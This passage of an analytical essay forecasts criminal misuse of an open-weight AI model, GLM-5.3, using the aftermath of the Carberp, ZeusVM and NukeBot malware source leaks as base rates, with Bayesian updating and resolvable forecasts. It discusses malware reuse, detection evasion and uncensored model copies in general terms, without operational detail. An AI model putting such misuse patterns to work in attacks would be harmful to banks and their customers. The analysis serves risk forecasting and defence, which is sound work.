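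The hybrids did appear. KINS contained Carberp's bootkit by October 2013, and *A New Trojan in Town* (Tamir, 2014) described Zberp, which combined Carberp with ZeusVM and targeted more than 450 financial institutions. Zberp's developers had slightly altered the Carberp code that takes control of a browser so that security products would not recognise it. SecurityWeek's *Carberp Successor Bolek Banking Trojan Emerges* reported another descendant, Bolek, in 2016, and Asinovsky (2017) found Zberp in a small campaign more than four years after the leak. According to a 2014 agency document described in iTnews' *CIA used Carberp code to build persistent malware*, the CIA also took components from Carberp to make its own malware survive a restart.

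Including Carbanak, that makes five known users of the code, far short of 30 variants, though nobody seems to have made a full count. Baylor's starting point was also doubtful, since he called Ice IX "devastating" when Kaspersky had found almost nothing new in it.

The bigger error was about who would be robbed. American Banker warned of thefts from customers' accounts, but Carbanak's operators robbed the banks themselves, usually of $2.5 million to $10 million each. According to Securelist's *The Great Bank Robbery* (2015), they probably first succeeded between February and April 2014. When Kaspersky first investigated money vanishing from a Ukrainian bank's cash machines, it took the case for an ordinary malware attack. According to Softpedia's *Advanced cyber threat strikes Russian financial institutions*, the security companies Group-IB and Fox-IT described the gang in December 2014,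 18 months after the leak. Kaspersky waited until February 2015 to do so because the police had asked it not to share details.

David Harley of the security company ESET expected the Carberp leak to bring a short-term surge from low-skilled copyists and a weaker long-term effect, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Carberp code leak could lead to new wave of attacks* (2013). The worst known damage came later, from skilled robbers. Anyone scoring these forecasts at the end of 2013 would have known about little besides KINS.

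### ZeusVM: new botnets but no visible boom

When the ZeusVM leak became public in July 2015, Hendrik Adrian of MalwareMustDie told The Register to expect more botnets, since anyone with the builder could now set one up. Schick (2015), writing for IBM, thought a sharp increase was possible before the end of summer. Help Net Security reported that at least ten botnets were already using the builder's default picture to hide their settings, and that six of them were working.

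Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and botnets, counts the control servers it finds each year. Its figures for the years before and after the leak show no boom:

| Malware | Control servers, 2014 | Control servers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 2,246 | 178 |
| Citadel | 1,127 | 203 |
| KINS or ZeusVM | 303 | 282 |
| All malware | 7,182 | 7,314 |

ZeusVM had more control servers than any other banking malware in 2016, but only because its older rivals had collapsed. The leak may have kept it from declining with them. But by 2017 it had dropped out of Spamhaus's top 20, so it had at most 131 servers.

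These counts are a rough test. They would miss a brief surge in late 2015, and they exclude servers hidden behind Tor. Spamhaus used the name KINS in 2014 and VMZeuS in 2016, although Dell SecureWorks' *Banking Botnets* treats the two as one family. A control server may manage ten infected computers or ten thousand, so a steady number of servers doesn't prove that the number of victims was steady.

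### NukeBot: most people who compiled it never attacked anyone

NukeBot's developer, who called himself Gosya, began advertising it in December 2016. The program worked, but he gave nobody a test copy and sold it under several names, so criminals thought he was a scammer and forums banned him. In March 2017 he posted the source code on GitHub, apparently to prove it was genuine.

IBM's *An Uncommon Tale of a Failed Banking Trojan Vendor* predicted that botnet operators would compile NukeBot's code, that other developers might reuse parts of it, and that real thefts were likely "in the coming months". IBM X-Force published this on 28 March, before anyone had detected NukeBot in a real attack.

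All of this happened on a small scale. Three months after the release, Securelist's *The NukeBot banking Trojan* reported that most samples were tests, with the control server on the user's own computer or local network. Only 2–5% were ready for use in attacks, mainly against French and American banks. In July somebody put NukeBot code into a program called Jimmy, which also mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Securelist's *Jimmy Nukebot* found that the mining had earned about $45 by late August.

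Kaspersky's *NukeBot* warned that a large campaign might follow. Proofpoint's *TinyNuke Banking Malware Targets French Entities*, which uses the malware's other name, counted dozens of campaigns in 2018 and a handful in the next two years, then reported a modest revival in 2021. Proofpoint attributes most of the 2021 campaigns to a group that had used NukeBot since 2018 and had a version that was never made public. Counting every NukeBot attack as a result of Gosya's post would therefore exaggerate the post's effect.

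In all three cases, the experts were right that criminals would reuse the code. Reuse is easy to predict, at least for a working program that many people have noticed. The experts were worse at predicting how much damage would follow, who would suffer it and when the damage would become public. Three cases can't establish how accurate such forecasts usually are, and reporters may prefer to quote experts who expect trouble. Some forecasts are also too vague to score. In 2018 Kaspersky's *Recently leaked malware source code isn’t Carbanak* said that another leak would probably have "a huge ripple effect", a prediction that almost any outcome could satisfy.

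### Choosing a class and adjusting for the release

A forecaster should first decide which class a release belongs to: code to build on, a builder, or a new capability such as EternalBlue. The class isn't always obvious. Some early reports treated the ZeusVM leak as a source code leak, but CIO's *Leak of ZeusVM malware building tool might cause botnet surge* explained that the leak did not include the code malware writers would need to create more powerful variants.

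The class can depend on the user. GLM-5.3 gives a new capability to a gang that could not write exploits, but adds much less for a government unit that already has a team that can. Forecasters should therefore state whose use of GLM-5.3 in attacks they are predicting.

Each stage then needs its own probability and deadline. In the table of lags, seven of the twelve leaks with usable dates had a derivative within about a month, which supports a high probability for modification but is weak evidence about serious attacks. Multiplying the probabilities of all five stages would give too low an estimate, because criminals can skip stages and use an unmodified model.

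The samples for any one class are tiny. The record includes two well-documented leaks of working exploits, EternalBlue and Hacking Team's Flash exploit, and criminals used both within a month. Two out of two doesn't justify 100%. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

This is only a starting point, because leaked exploits that caused no harm are less likely to be in the record. The forecaster then has to adjust it for the particular release.

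Hardware is the clearest reason to adjust the forecast for a large model. GLM-5.3 is too big to run on a home computer, so a forecaster should lower the estimate of misuse by amateurs in the first few months. The estimate for serious attacks should fall much less, because a ransomware gang can afford to rent computers.

Installation matters because many people who download a dangerous program never get it working or never intend to attack anyone. Over 95% of the NukeBot samples came from this group. Programs like Ollama make models easier to set up than malware, but someone with a running model still has to find victims and get into their networks.

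A release has less effect when substitutes are already available, though attackers may use it just as often. By the summer of 2015, criminals could already get the source code of the banking programs Zeus, Carberp, KINS and Tinba for free, which may be why the release of ZeusVM's builder made so little difference to the number of control servers. Carbanak's developers also drew on public material, and Google Cloud found that all the exploits in Carbanak's source code were well documented elsewhere.

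The substitutes for a model include future releases. If Z.ai publishes a better model in 2027, criminals will probably switch to it for attacks that might otherwise have involved GLM-5.3. A forecast of misuse should therefore be lower for one model than for open-weight models in general.

### How much to learn from silence

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether GLM-5.3 will lead to a serious attributed attack within three years of its release. An attack is serious if it costs at least $10 million or stops an essential service for a day. It is attributed if investigators publicly name GLM-5.3 or a derivative as a tool the attackers used.

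All the probabilities in this example are assumptions. The forecaster starts with the 75% from Laplace's rule and raises it to 80%, because three years is a long time and a model stays useful after people patch particular flaws. She thinks investigators have a 75% chance of identifying the model in time. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a starting forecast of 60%.

A 60% forecast means that, of 100 releases like this one, 60 would lead to a serious attributed attack within three years. If 70% of those attacks would still be unseen after six weeks, 42 of the 60 releases would have produced no public sign of an attack by then. Neither would the other 40 releases. That makes 82 releases with no public sign of an attack, 42 of which would lead to one, so seeing no sign after six weeks lowers the forecast from 60% to 42 ÷ 82, or about 51%.

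If only 20% of the attacks would still be unseen after fifteen months, 12 of the sixty are still silent at that point. The forecast falls to 12 ÷ 52, or about 23%. In general, where *s* is the share still unseen:

Forecast after silence = 0.6 × *s* ÷ (0.6 × *s* + 0.4)

The result depends heavily on how quickly attacks come to light:

| Time since release | Faster reporting: share unseen | Forecast | Slower reporting: share unseen | Forecast |
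|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 70% | 51% | 95% | 59% |
| Fifteen months | 20% | 23% | 50% | 43% |

The slower figures are probably more realistic for a privately run model, because it leaves so little evidence. Carbanak shows the risk of relying on the faster figures. A forecaster using them would have been down to an estimate of 23% fifteen months after the Carberp leak, three months before Group-IB and Fox-IT described the gang.

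Less than six weeks had passed when Lambert pointed out in early October that no attacks had been attributed. On these assumptions, the lack of attributed attacks justified lowering the forecast by one to nine percentage points. That was some evidence for his view, but far too little to settle the argument. If there were still no attributed attacks at the end of November 2027, that would be much stronger evidence.

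The same test applies to early signs of alarm. In October, software makers disclosed a wave of critical flaws. Suppose such a wave had a 60% chance of happening if GLM-5.3 was going to lead to a serious attributed attack, and a 50% chance if it wasn't, since researchers were finding flaws with closed models anyway. The wave would then raise the forecast from 51% to about 56%. The appearance of modified copies within days of release should hardly change the forecast, because popular models now get them whether or not a serious attack follows.

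A well-supported attribution, however, would settle the question at once. Someone who reassures people after six weeks could therefore be suddenly and embarrassingly proved wrong, while someone who raised the alarm can keep saying "not yet" for years unless they set a deadline.

### Warning signs that people can count

Downloads and uncensored copies of a model are easy to count but are poor measures of attacks, as were the NukeBot samples that nobody used against a bank. The counts below measure something closer to actual crime. The thresholds are judgements, and forecasters should set their own before they see the figures.

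| What to count | Reading that should raise the forecast |
|---|---|
| Attackers' servers and computers on which investigators find an open-weight model | More than a fifth of those examined in a quarter |
| Paid criminal AI services that researchers trace to open weights (one of seven in 2023) | More than half |
| New versions of any one such service | At least one a month for six months |
| Days from a patch to the first attack on the flaw it fixes | The median halves within a year |
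| Sellers offering unmonitored access to large models on criminal forums | At least five with confirmed customers |

The time from patch to attack is the most ambiguous of these measures, because criminals can also use closed models to study patches. A fall in that time would be stronger evidence about open weights if it was greatest among gangs whose servers contained them. The first count is biased because investigators mostly see the servers of careless attackers.

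### Four forecasts

These forecasts date from 5 December 2026, and their probabilities are judgements informed by the malware record. The first forecast covers the next model that overtakes GLM-5.3, and the others cover GLM-5.3 and its derivatives.

| Forecast | Probability | Resolves as "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| The next open-weight model to beat GLM-5.3 in CAISI's ExploitBench tests gets an uncensored version within seven days of its release | 90% | A public upload has a date in that period, and a published test shows that it answers at least 80% of harmful requests. Void if no such model comes out by the end of 2027 |
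| Criminals sell a maintained service that runs on GLM-5.3 by 30 June 2027 | 30% | Researchers identify the model from code, network traffic or server files, and find paying customers and at least two updates |
| Someone other than Z.ai makes GLM-5.3 much better at writing exploits by 31 December 2027 | 15% | In an independent test with the same agent program and budget, the derivative completes at least 50% more exploits than the official version |
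| Investigators attribute a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 30 November 2027 | 25% | A court, a government agency or two security companies name the model, citing evidence from the attackers' computers, servers or accounts, and the attack meets the definition of "serious" above |

The probability of a criminal service is fairly low, even though Citadel appeared seven months after the Zeus leak, because criminals can get much of what they need from legitimate hosting companies and free AI agent programs. A capability upgrade is even less likely because few outsiders have the skill and computing power to improve a model this large, and those who do may prefer to start with its successor.

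The 25% estimate for a serious attack comes from the slower reporting assumptions. Of the 100 imaginary releases, 30 would have led to an attributed attack by the end of November 2027. If six of those attacks were known by early December 2026, 94 releases would have no known attributed attack, and 24 of them would produce one over the following year. The probability is therefore 24 ÷ 94, or about 25%.

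If the deadline passes without the required evidence, the last three forecasts resolve as "no", even if many people suspect GLM-5.3 was involved. This rule makes them possible to score, but a "no" on the last one would not rule out a serious attack in which nobody identified the model.
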